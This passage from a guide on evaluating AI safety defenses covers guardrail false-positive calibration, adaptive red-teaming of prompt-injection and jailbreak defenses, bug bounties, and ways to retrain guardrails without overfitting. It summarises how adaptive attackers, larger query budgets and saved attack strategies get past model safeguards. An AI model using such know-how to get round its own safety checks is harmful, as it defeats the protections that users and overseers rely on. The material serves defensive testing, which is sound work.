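Defenses are best compared at the same false-positive rate, measured on traffic like your own, because the ranking can depend on that rate. At its default threshold, Fomin's classifier caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, against 48.5% for Prompt Guard 2. With its threshold set to match Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, it caught only 20.4%. A company that could tolerate a rate of 3% would instead compare the classifier with Llama Guard at that rate, where the classifier caught 55.6% and Llama Guard 28.9%.

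1. Decide how many false alarms a day are acceptable, and convert that number into a false-positive rate.
2. Take a random sample of recent traffic and set each defense's threshold to flag that share of it. If harmful prompts make up only 0.1% of traffic, nobody needs to label the sample, because the share flagged will be within 0.1 points of the false-positive rate. (This is too imprecise for targets near 0.1%, which do need labels.)
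3. Check the rate on a second sample from a later week. At a rate of 1%, about 9,500 prompts give a margin of error of 0.2 points.
4. If a defense gives only yes-or-no verdicts, measure its rate and set the others to match.
5. Report the detection rate for each type of attack at that setting, along with the precision for several plausible shares of harmful prompts.

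## Let people attack the defense before and after release

Once a defense is in use, someone whose request it blocks can change the request and try again. A static test can't measure how well the defense withstands these repeated attempts, because the testers choose every attack before they examine the defense. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defense responds and changes the attack, so the result shows how hard it is to find an attack that works.

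A defense can do well in its developers' tests and still fail when other people attack it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of 12 published defenses more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Settle the terms before the test

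An adaptive test has no fixed list of items, so its result depends on who attacks, what they can see and how long they keep going. A developer who settles these points afterwards can make almost any defense look strong. For the email agent, a plan might look like this:

| Decide in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | Testers can email the agent and read its replies, but can't see its reasoning or the guardrail's scores |
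| Budget | Four people with 25 hours each, plus $2,000 for automated attacks |
| Number of tries | Up to 150 emails for each of 50 target actions |
| Success | The logs show that the agent carried out the whole target action |
| Stopping rule | Stop on each target after one success or 150 emails, and report all 50 targets |

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only the final output. Smaller differences in access matter too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had AI models attack other models in 100 simulated agent tasks. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and a limit of 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 tasks when the attacker couldn't read its reasoning, and in 92 when the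 attacker could.

The number of attempts can change the result much more. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred (cited in Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). Some targets were probably much harder than others, as with past-tense requests, because otherwise the rate would have risen faster.

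The definition of a successful attack should be one that an outsider could apply. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack only if the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted, with nearly every detail correct. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, in case some had exploited a flaw in the scoring. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, three judge models voted on each apparent success.

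The stopping rule prevents a developer from ending the test during a lucky streak. If each try has a 2% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that the first 50 tries all fail.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of seven defenses for agents. With Qwen3-4B as the agent's model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the adaptive ones 41.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

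The comparison is imperfect because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones, which take far more resources to run, were limited to a "vulnerable subset" of 40. If those 40 cases were easier to attack, the fixed attacks would have done better on them too, and the gap would be smaller. With only 40 cases, a success rate near 42% for a single defense also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

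He and colleagues' own defense, which trains the agent to check that its actions follow from the user's task, did much better. Six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time on average with one model and 3.75% with the other. These averages match 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs (six attacks on each of 40 cases). An attacker who tried all six attacks on every case might have succeeded on as many as 7 of the 40 cases (about 18%) with the first model and 9 (about 23%) with the second. The team that built the defense also chose the attacks, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing.

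A defense outside the model held up in another test from June 2026. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules and blocks any the rules don't permit. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they designed to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

That attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that tailoring it to Progent made it less persuasive to the agent, but they didn't test this by running it on the agent without Progent. They also wrote a single template by hand, which reflected the defense's design but didn't change in response to its verdicts. The agent was a small model. Under attack, it completed fewer tasks with Progent (27.1%) than without (45.2%). The result is encouraging for this type of defense, but it needs to be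 repeated with stronger attackers.

Kurakin and colleagues used a much stronger one in November 2026. Their best attacker was a team of 16 agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, with up to 320 queries per task. The table shows the share of the 100 tasks in which each model resisted:

| Model under attack | After 150 queries | After 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
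| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Even against the most robust model, the attacker succeeded in 13 tasks within the first 150 queries and in another 21 within the next 170. There is no sign that its successes were slowing, so a larger query budget might well have lowered the 66%.

These figures describe the models rather than finished products. For the Gemini models, the team switched off the safety classifiers and other surrounding defenses. Most of the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model could not resist just by recognising danger. In a smaller test on different tasks, a version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 tasks within 25 queries against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its surrounding defenses switched on.

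### What zero successes show

If testers make 300 independent tries and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. With a true success rate of p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. This is the same 3/n rule as for harmless prompts with no false alarms. At a 1% success rate, 10,000 tries would still produce about 100 successes.

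The bound applies only to attackers like those in the test. Three weaker Gemini models each attacked Gemini 4 Argon in Kurakin and colleagues' 100 tasks, and none succeeded within 150 queries. (Another of their tables lists Argon's resistance to one of the three as 99.1%, not 100%.) Zero successes in 100 tasks give an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, but the strongest attacker succeeded in 13 of the 100.

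Tries are often not independent either. If 300 tries are variations on ten ideas, and variations on the same idea tend to fail together, the test is worth little more than ten tries. The upper bound is then 26%.

Attackers also learn from one target to the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the strongest attacker in 35% of tasks when the attacker had no record of successful strategies and couldn't build one. When the attacker could save what had worked and reuse it in later tasks, the model resisted in only 5%. A test that resets the attacker after every target won't measure the effect of this learning.

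### Bounties and government testers

Testing should continue after release, when many more people will attack the defense. A company can learn from them by paying bounties to outsiders who get past the defense.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) fixed its terms in advance. Researchers had to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app, to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would receive $25,000. Someone who got all five answers by using a different prompt for each question would not qualify for the main prize, though OpenAI might grant a smaller award. The prize could therefore go unclaimed even if the model had serious weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent but private and raised the reward to $50,000.

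According to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), Anthropic was paying up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in July 2025, while Google's bug bounty program excluded jailbreaks, Meta's covered only privacy and security issues, and DeepSeek had none.

If nobody wins a bounty, the result is hard to interpret unless the company also records how many people tried and for how long. Government testers often report the time they needed, which is more useful. The UK's AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the institute's red team, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

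The times also vary by subject. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a buyer should ask which requests a figure covers. A model's general capability is a poor substitute for such a test, since it explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

The hours experts spend breaking a defense may become a less reliable measure of how difficult it is to break as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

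Government institutes also depend on companies for early access. Anthropic let the UK institute test Mythos 5 but did not give it Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Claims at launch and what followed

The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. The company announced that testers had found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. CyberScoop pointed out that Anthropic didn't say whether they had found partial ones. A hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

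Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

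Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The model returned on July 1. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier will block new ones.

The launch claim and the Amazon finding are compatible, because the claim concerned universal jailbreaks and the bypass was narrow. The defense held by the terms of Anthropic's claim, and the company knew of no universal jailbreak as of June 30. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of testing in total before launch. If that meant 3,000 hours, the 95% upper bound would be about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of similar testing. At that rate, outsiders who spent 100,000 hours on the model after release could find about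 100. The calculation assumes that testers are as likely to succeed in their first hour as in their hundredth, which probably overstates the defense's strength.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack takes and how easy the technique is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools normally gets a 0 regardless of the other factors, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon finding would probably get a 0 too. The scale is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond. But a company that has promised its customers to block certain requests should count any bypass as a failure, even if other models would have answered the same requests.

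Some reports don't lead to a documented fix. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on December 5, relays a researcher's claim that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots described in July still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about it.

According to Kurakin and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that attacks reused from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. A month later, their own adaptive attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in up to 34% of tasks. The tasks differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole increase. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should combine several layers of defense instead of relying only on the model's training.

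In the spring of 2026, the UK institute's red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team shares such findings with the companies, which can fix specific problems very quickly. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

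### How large a budget is fair?

Tests with very large budgets can overstate everyday risk, because few people who get a refusal from a chatbot will use 16 agents to get around it. An attacker may also know less than the one in the test. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker received a score after every attempt, while someone who emails a company's agent may never learn what it did with the message. They would need their own copy of the system to practise on, which is easy to get if anyone can buy the product but much harder if the company built it in-house.

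Nasr and colleagues justify large attack budgets by saying they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the design and have plenty of computing power. On this view, a defense that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the way good encryption is.

That is the right standard for a developer who claims nobody can beat a defense. It is less useful for estimating how many attacks will succeed next month, because that also depends on how many people try and how much they are willing to spend.

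Suppose an attacker spends 50 cents per query, including the cost of their own AI model. A full search of 320 queries then costs $160. At a success rate of 34%, each success costs at most about $470 on average, since successful searches end early. Hardly anyone would pay that to make a chatbot write an insult, but it would be well worth it to a fraudster who wants an email agent to redirect a $20,000 payment.

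An attack that takes an unrealistic amount of effort today may also become routine before the company next replaces its guardrail. An expert who spends ten hours on a universal jailbreak may publish it, and everyone else can then use it with almost no effort. Better models also make the search for attacks more effective. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, average resistance across the seven models fell from 38.7% to 23.1%.

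Testers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred, so buyers can use the rate that fits how often they expect attackers to try.

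## Repair a defense without tuning it to the next test

When a test finds a gap in a defense, the quickest repair is to train the defense on the examples it missed. Its score on that test will go up, but a developer who stops there can't tell whether the defense has learned to handle the threat or only the test. Other repairs change how the defense learns or applies its policy, so that it might also handle threats nobody has collected examples of. These repairs take more work, and the evidence that they help with new threats is mixed.

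### Train on the missed examples

Adding missed examples to the training data is a good way to stop a known attack. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model on past-tense requests, it learned to refuse new ones, but it also refused many more harmless requests.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026), from AWS AI Labs, automates this kind of repair for agents. An attacker model writes requests using strategies from an archive, and a test environment runs the resulting tool calls to help determine whether they break the policy. The guardrail then trains on a balanced mix of violations and permitted calls. Compared with only putting the policy in the agent's prompt, the final guardrail cut attack success by 40–44% and rejected fewer harmless requests. A 50% attack success rate, for example, would fall to 28–30%.

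Adding new strategies to the archive between rounds reduced attack success more than keeping the archive fixed did. The extra reduction was on attacks from the same domain as the training data, so it is evidence that retraining can keep up with attackers, but not that the guardrail can apply unfamiliar rules.

### Alter the policy during training

Guardrails such as Llama Guard receive a list of forbidden categories with every prompt, so a company can replace the list with its own. But if the list never changed during training, the model could have learned to answer correctly without using it.

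In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) treated the MLCommons categories as the familiar policy and tested guardrails on 2,333 prompts labelled under eight categories for financial services, such as misconduct and disclosure of confidential information.

To make a model pay attention to the policy, they took 24,096 training prompts from Aegis 2.0 and added a second copy of each with an altered policy:

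- For 16,344 prompts, they deleted one to five categories at random. If the prompt was unsafe, they kept at least one category that it violated, so the label stayed the same.
- For 7,752 safe prompts, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a category or add a new one so that the policy forbade the prompt. The label then changed to unsafe.

One prompt that asked whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal changed from safe to unsafe under a new category on the ethical treatment of animals.

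The table compares a small model trained this way with existing guardrails and with general-purpose models that had no guardrail training:

| Model | F1, Aegis | F1, finance | Detection, finance | Precision, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no guardrail training | 0.72 | 0.54 | 98% | 38% |
| The same, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 | 55% | 99% |
| The same, altered policies | 0.87 | 0.83 | 78% | 90% |
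| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 55% | 80% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 63% | 78% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 74% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no guardrail training | 0.83 | 0.81 | 83% | 79% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, no guardrail training | 0.83 | 0.86 | 80% | 95% |

With altered policies, the 1B model matched the best of the larger guardrails on finance and lost nothing on Aegis. The first row implies that at most about 39% of the finance prompts are unsafe, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of at most about 0.56. The model's 0.83 is therefore a real improvement, and extra data alone doesn't explain it, because training on duplicates of the original examples gave 0.67.

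Part of the gain comes from flagging more prompts. Judging by the precision figures, the false-positive rate on finance rose from under 1% to as much as 6%, and lowering the ordinary version's threshold might have closed some of the gap. The model's improvement at naming the violated category is better evidence that it reads the policy. Its F1 on that task was 0.39, compared with 0.02 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.19 before any fine-tuning.

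The method did less for a second model, Gemma 2 2B. Its F1 on finance was 0.81 before training, 0.75 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.80 after fine-tuning with altered policies. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests under a partly unfamiliar policy, fine-tuning with altered policies lowered its detection rate from 64% to 57%.

Liu and colleagues also used 800 other finance prompts to guide development, so finance was not an entirely new domain for their method. On a medical benchmark, the 1B model detected 99% of harmful prompts, compared with 94% after ordinary fine-tuning, but that benchmark has no harmless prompts, so it can't measure how often the model wrongly flags them. The researchers did not specifically test jailbreaks.

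In the last two rows of the table, both general-purpose 8B models had a higher F1 on finance than the guardrails their makers had built from them. This suggests that a company with an unusual policy should try the simpler option of putting the policy in a general-purpose model's prompt before it pays for training, although an 8B model costs more to run than a 1B one.

Altered policies can also teach a model a new shortcut. Liu and colleagues' edits only turned safe prompts into unsafe ones. When they used the edits without the deletions, the model caught every unsafe finance prompt, but half the prompts it flagged were safe. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that training on fixed policies can also make guardrails too strict under unfamiliar policies.

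*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this shortcut by pairing each training image with one policy that blocks it and one that allows it. The 1,908 pairs contain equal numbers of both labels, so a model that ignored the policy would be right only half the time. *SingGuard* (2026), a guardrail for text and images from Ant Group, also trains on edits in both directions. When the rules changed, it was 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for a general-purpose model.

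### Let the user write the policy

Some guardrails are designed to take a different policy from each customer. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. A general list of harms wouldn't mention refunds, but the airline could give the paper's guardrail a rule against offering them.

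To train DynaGuard, the team combined about 5,000 rules into 40,000 policies and had language models write conversations that follow or break them. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data. DynaGuard 8B had an F1 of 73.1 on DynaBench, compared with 60.7 for the general-purpose model it was built from and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3.

To see how much of this came from the policy data, Hoover and colleagues trained a 4B model on different mixtures:

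| Training data | F1, WildGuard's test | F1, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary safety data | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Custom policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, with twice as many fine-tuning examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Training on ordinary safety data barely helped with custom rules. Training on custom policies helped a good deal with ordinary harms, though less than safety data did. No mixture was best at both, so a company that switches to this kind of guardrail should check that it still catches ordinary harms.

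### Show the same case in several formats

A guardrail that applies a rule correctly in familiar formats can still miss a violation in an unfamiliar one, such as the record of an agent's tool calls. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) built about 8,500 training examples from 1,000 publicly available safety cases. They presented each case as a prompt, a conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together, and included an answer to judge where the source had one.

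They fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on these examples and rewarded it for representing different versions of the same case in similar ways. Without that reward, average F1 on three new benchmarks fell by 20.5 points. They also ran other teams' guardrails on the same benchmarks, which provides an outside check on DynaGuard:

| Guardrail | ATBench (agent records) | PolicyGuardBench (agent records with a policy) | DynaBench (conversations with a policy) |
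|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard 4B | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard 0.6B, with added policies | 66.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |

DynaGuard's result on its own benchmark held up, but it did no better than Llama Guard 3 on PolicyGuardBench, even though that benchmark also supplies a policy. PolicyGuardBench's format is a likely reason, since DynaGuard was trained on conversations. PolicyGuard, whose makers also built PolicyGuardBench, did very well on that benchmark but missed nearly everything on ATBench.

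In the last row, Pham and colleagues addressed one weakness by adding training examples based on policies. F1 rose by 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench but by only 0.1 and 0.4 points on the other two benchmarks. The policies came from PolicyGuardBench's own training data, so the guardrail mostly learned that benchmark's kind of policy.

Training on several formats slightly reduced performance on familiar material, with F1 falling by an average of 0.35 points across eight tests of prompts and answers. But the training data already included agent records, so ATBench was new to UniGuard mainly in its layout. UniGuard's F1 on ATBench was 66.4, while flagging everything scores 66.7 on any test in which half the items are unsafe. Pham and colleagues don't claim that their method works for new kinds of harm.

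### Compare each answer with stored policies

Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, store each policy separately instead of leaving it in a prompt or spread across a model's weights. PolicyMem converts a policy's description into eight directions in a 256-dimensional space. It converts a prompt and its answer into a vector of length 1 in the same space, then measures how closely that vector matches policy p:

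eₚ = ‖Uₚᵀz‖²

Here z is the vector for the prompt and answer, and the columns of Uₚ are the policy's eight directions. If z has components of 0.6 and 0.3 along two of those directions and none along the others, eₚ is 0.36 + 0.09, or 0.45. The highest eₚ among the stored policies is the score for how likely the answer is to be unsafe.

The team tested this score by holding out one whole taxonomy at a time. They trained on four of five safety datasets, removed the fifth dataset's policies from the store and tested on that dataset's answers. The average AUC was 0.930, compared with 0.958 when training included all five. This means the chance of ranking an unsafe answer below a safe one rose from 4.2% to 7.0%. Performance fell much less than in Fomin's tests on left-out datasets.

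This is the best evidence of transfer for any of these repairs, but the test was easier than it sounds. The taxonomies cover many of the same harms, so removing one doesn't remove violence or fraud from the training data. Two of the datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, also draw on the same collection of conversations. A stricter test would leave out both, or remove a type of harm from all five datasets.

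The AUC also does not measure how well PolicyMem would perform at a fixed threshold, and Bei and colleagues caution that one threshold may not suit every taxonomy. The test did not include attackers who adapt to the guardrail.

With the Aegis policies added to its store but no labelled Aegis examples, PolicyMem reached 92% of the detection level it achieved after training on that dataset. It was much worse at naming the violated policy until it had about 50 examples of each. Learning new taxonomies also lowered F1 for unsafe answers in the four earlier ones by 1.6% on average.

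### Start from written principles

A developer can also have a language model generate training data from a written policy. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which got a successor in 2026. Their policy lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content, and a model uses it to write the harmful and harmless examples that the classifiers train on. If a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule to the policy and generate examples without waiting for real attacks.

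*BARRED* applies a similar idea to a company's own rules. It starts from a task description and a few unlabelled examples, breaks the subject into dimensions to cover it more fully, and has several models debate whether each generated example is correct. This saves much of the cost of labelling, but the data can only cover the dimensions the models generate. A test set generated from the same description would have the same gaps, as with WildGuard's list of fraud topics, so the final test should come from a different source.

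Another approach is to train a model to reason about the written policy before it decides. OpenAI has used this for refusal training, in a method it calls deliberative alignment. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, used it for a guardrail, which they trained on 167 policies from 19 taxonomies. During training, they varied which policies the guardrail saw and rewarded it for naming the right category as well as for the right verdict. These are the average accuracies on four benchmarks with familiar policies and four with unfamiliar ones:

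| Starting model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3% | 85.7% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.9% | 86.4% | 92.7% | 93.1% |

The training helped the older model on both kinds of policy. Qwen3 8B improved mostly on familiar policies, and its 0.4-point gain on unfamiliar ones is too small by itself to justify the training. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 83.3% on OpenAI's moderation set, one of the unfamiliar benchmarks.

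Li and colleagues' comparison also includes gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI guardrail that reasons about a policy the user supplies. It was 89.0% accurate on the unfamiliar benchmarks, less accurate than Qwen3 8B with no guardrail training. A guardrail that accepts a company's policy as input won't necessarily follow it well.

### How repeated use spoils a test set

If a developer tries several of these repairs and picks the one with the highest score, that score overestimates how well the repair works, as in the earlier example of 20 guardrail versions. The size of the overestimate depends on the number of repairs compared and the number of prompts used to test them.

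Suppose a developer tests 50 candidate guardrails, each with a true detection rate of 90%, on the same 400 harmful prompts. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 points. If the candidates' errors are independent, a normal approximation puts the highest of the 50 scores about 2.25 standard errors, or 3.4 points, too high on average. A developer who picks the top scorer would therefore report a detection rate of about 93.4% for a guardrail whose true rate is 90%.

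The same calculation for other numbers of candidates and prompts gives these average overestimates:

| Candidates tested | 400 harmful prompts | 1,600 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 4.1 points | 2.1 points |

Picking the best of five candidates by their test scores overestimates the winner's performance half as much as picking the best of 50, so even a team with a short list needs fresh prompts for its final score. Using four times as many prompts halves the overestimate. The overestimate is also smaller when the candidates are versions of one guardrail, because they usually miss many of the same prompts.

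Reading the missed prompts can distort the next score more than choosing by score does. A developer who sees that a guardrail missed twelve fake invoices will naturally add invoices to the training data. The next score may rise by far more than 3.4 points, even if the guardrail is no better at recognising other kinds of fraud.

### A repair routine

The developer can avoid most of this by dividing the test prompts into three sets before starting:

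| Set | What the repair team sees | How often they use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-finding | Every prompt and verdict; they may train on them | As often as they like |
| Selection | Only total scores for each threat | Once for each candidate repair |
| Final | Nothing until they have chosen a repair | Once |

All rewordings of one attack belong in the same set, and so do datasets with a common origin. Ideally, the final set comes from people who did not help write the other two. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a similar separation for a guardrail with user-defined policies. Its 1,000 test examples were not used to train the model or to choose which saved version to use.

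The team can then work through these steps:

1. Sort the missed prompts by likely cause. If the policy allows them, change the policy. If the guardrail catches the same request in another format, train on more formats. If it scores them just below the threshold, check whether a lower threshold would be affordable before retraining.
2. Train a few candidate repairs and compare them on the selection set. Set each one's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, because retraining can shift all the scores.
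3. Retest the chosen repair on old threats and on recent harmless traffic.
4. Run it once on the final set and report that score.

Step 3 matters because a repair can weaken a defense elsewhere, as happened to the malware detector that trained on disguised files.

For the email agent, the results of a repair for indirect injections might look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injections caught, fault-finding set (200) | 27% | 96% |
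| Injections caught, selection set (200) | 28% | 66% |
| Injections caught, final set (200) | 27% | 58% |
| Old threats caught (400) | 91% | 88% |
| Harmless emails flagged, later week | 3.0% | 3.8% |

The repair worked, but the company should expect it to catch about 58% of new injections, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The 96% score mostly reflects training on those prompts, and the team used the 66% score to choose this repair. If the agent receives 10,000 harmless emails a day, the repaired guardrail will raise 80 more false alarms a day.

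The drop on old threats is probably real, even though it looks small. Suppose the repaired guardrail misses 18 threats that it used to catch and catches 6 that it used to miss. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.02. The team should find out what the 18 have in common before release, since missing 18 assorted insults is much less serious than missing every request to redirect a payment.

If the team is disappointed by the 58% and changes the guardrail, they need new prompts for the next final test. They can move the old ones to the fault-finding set, where they are still useful. They should also let attackers try to break the repaired version before release.
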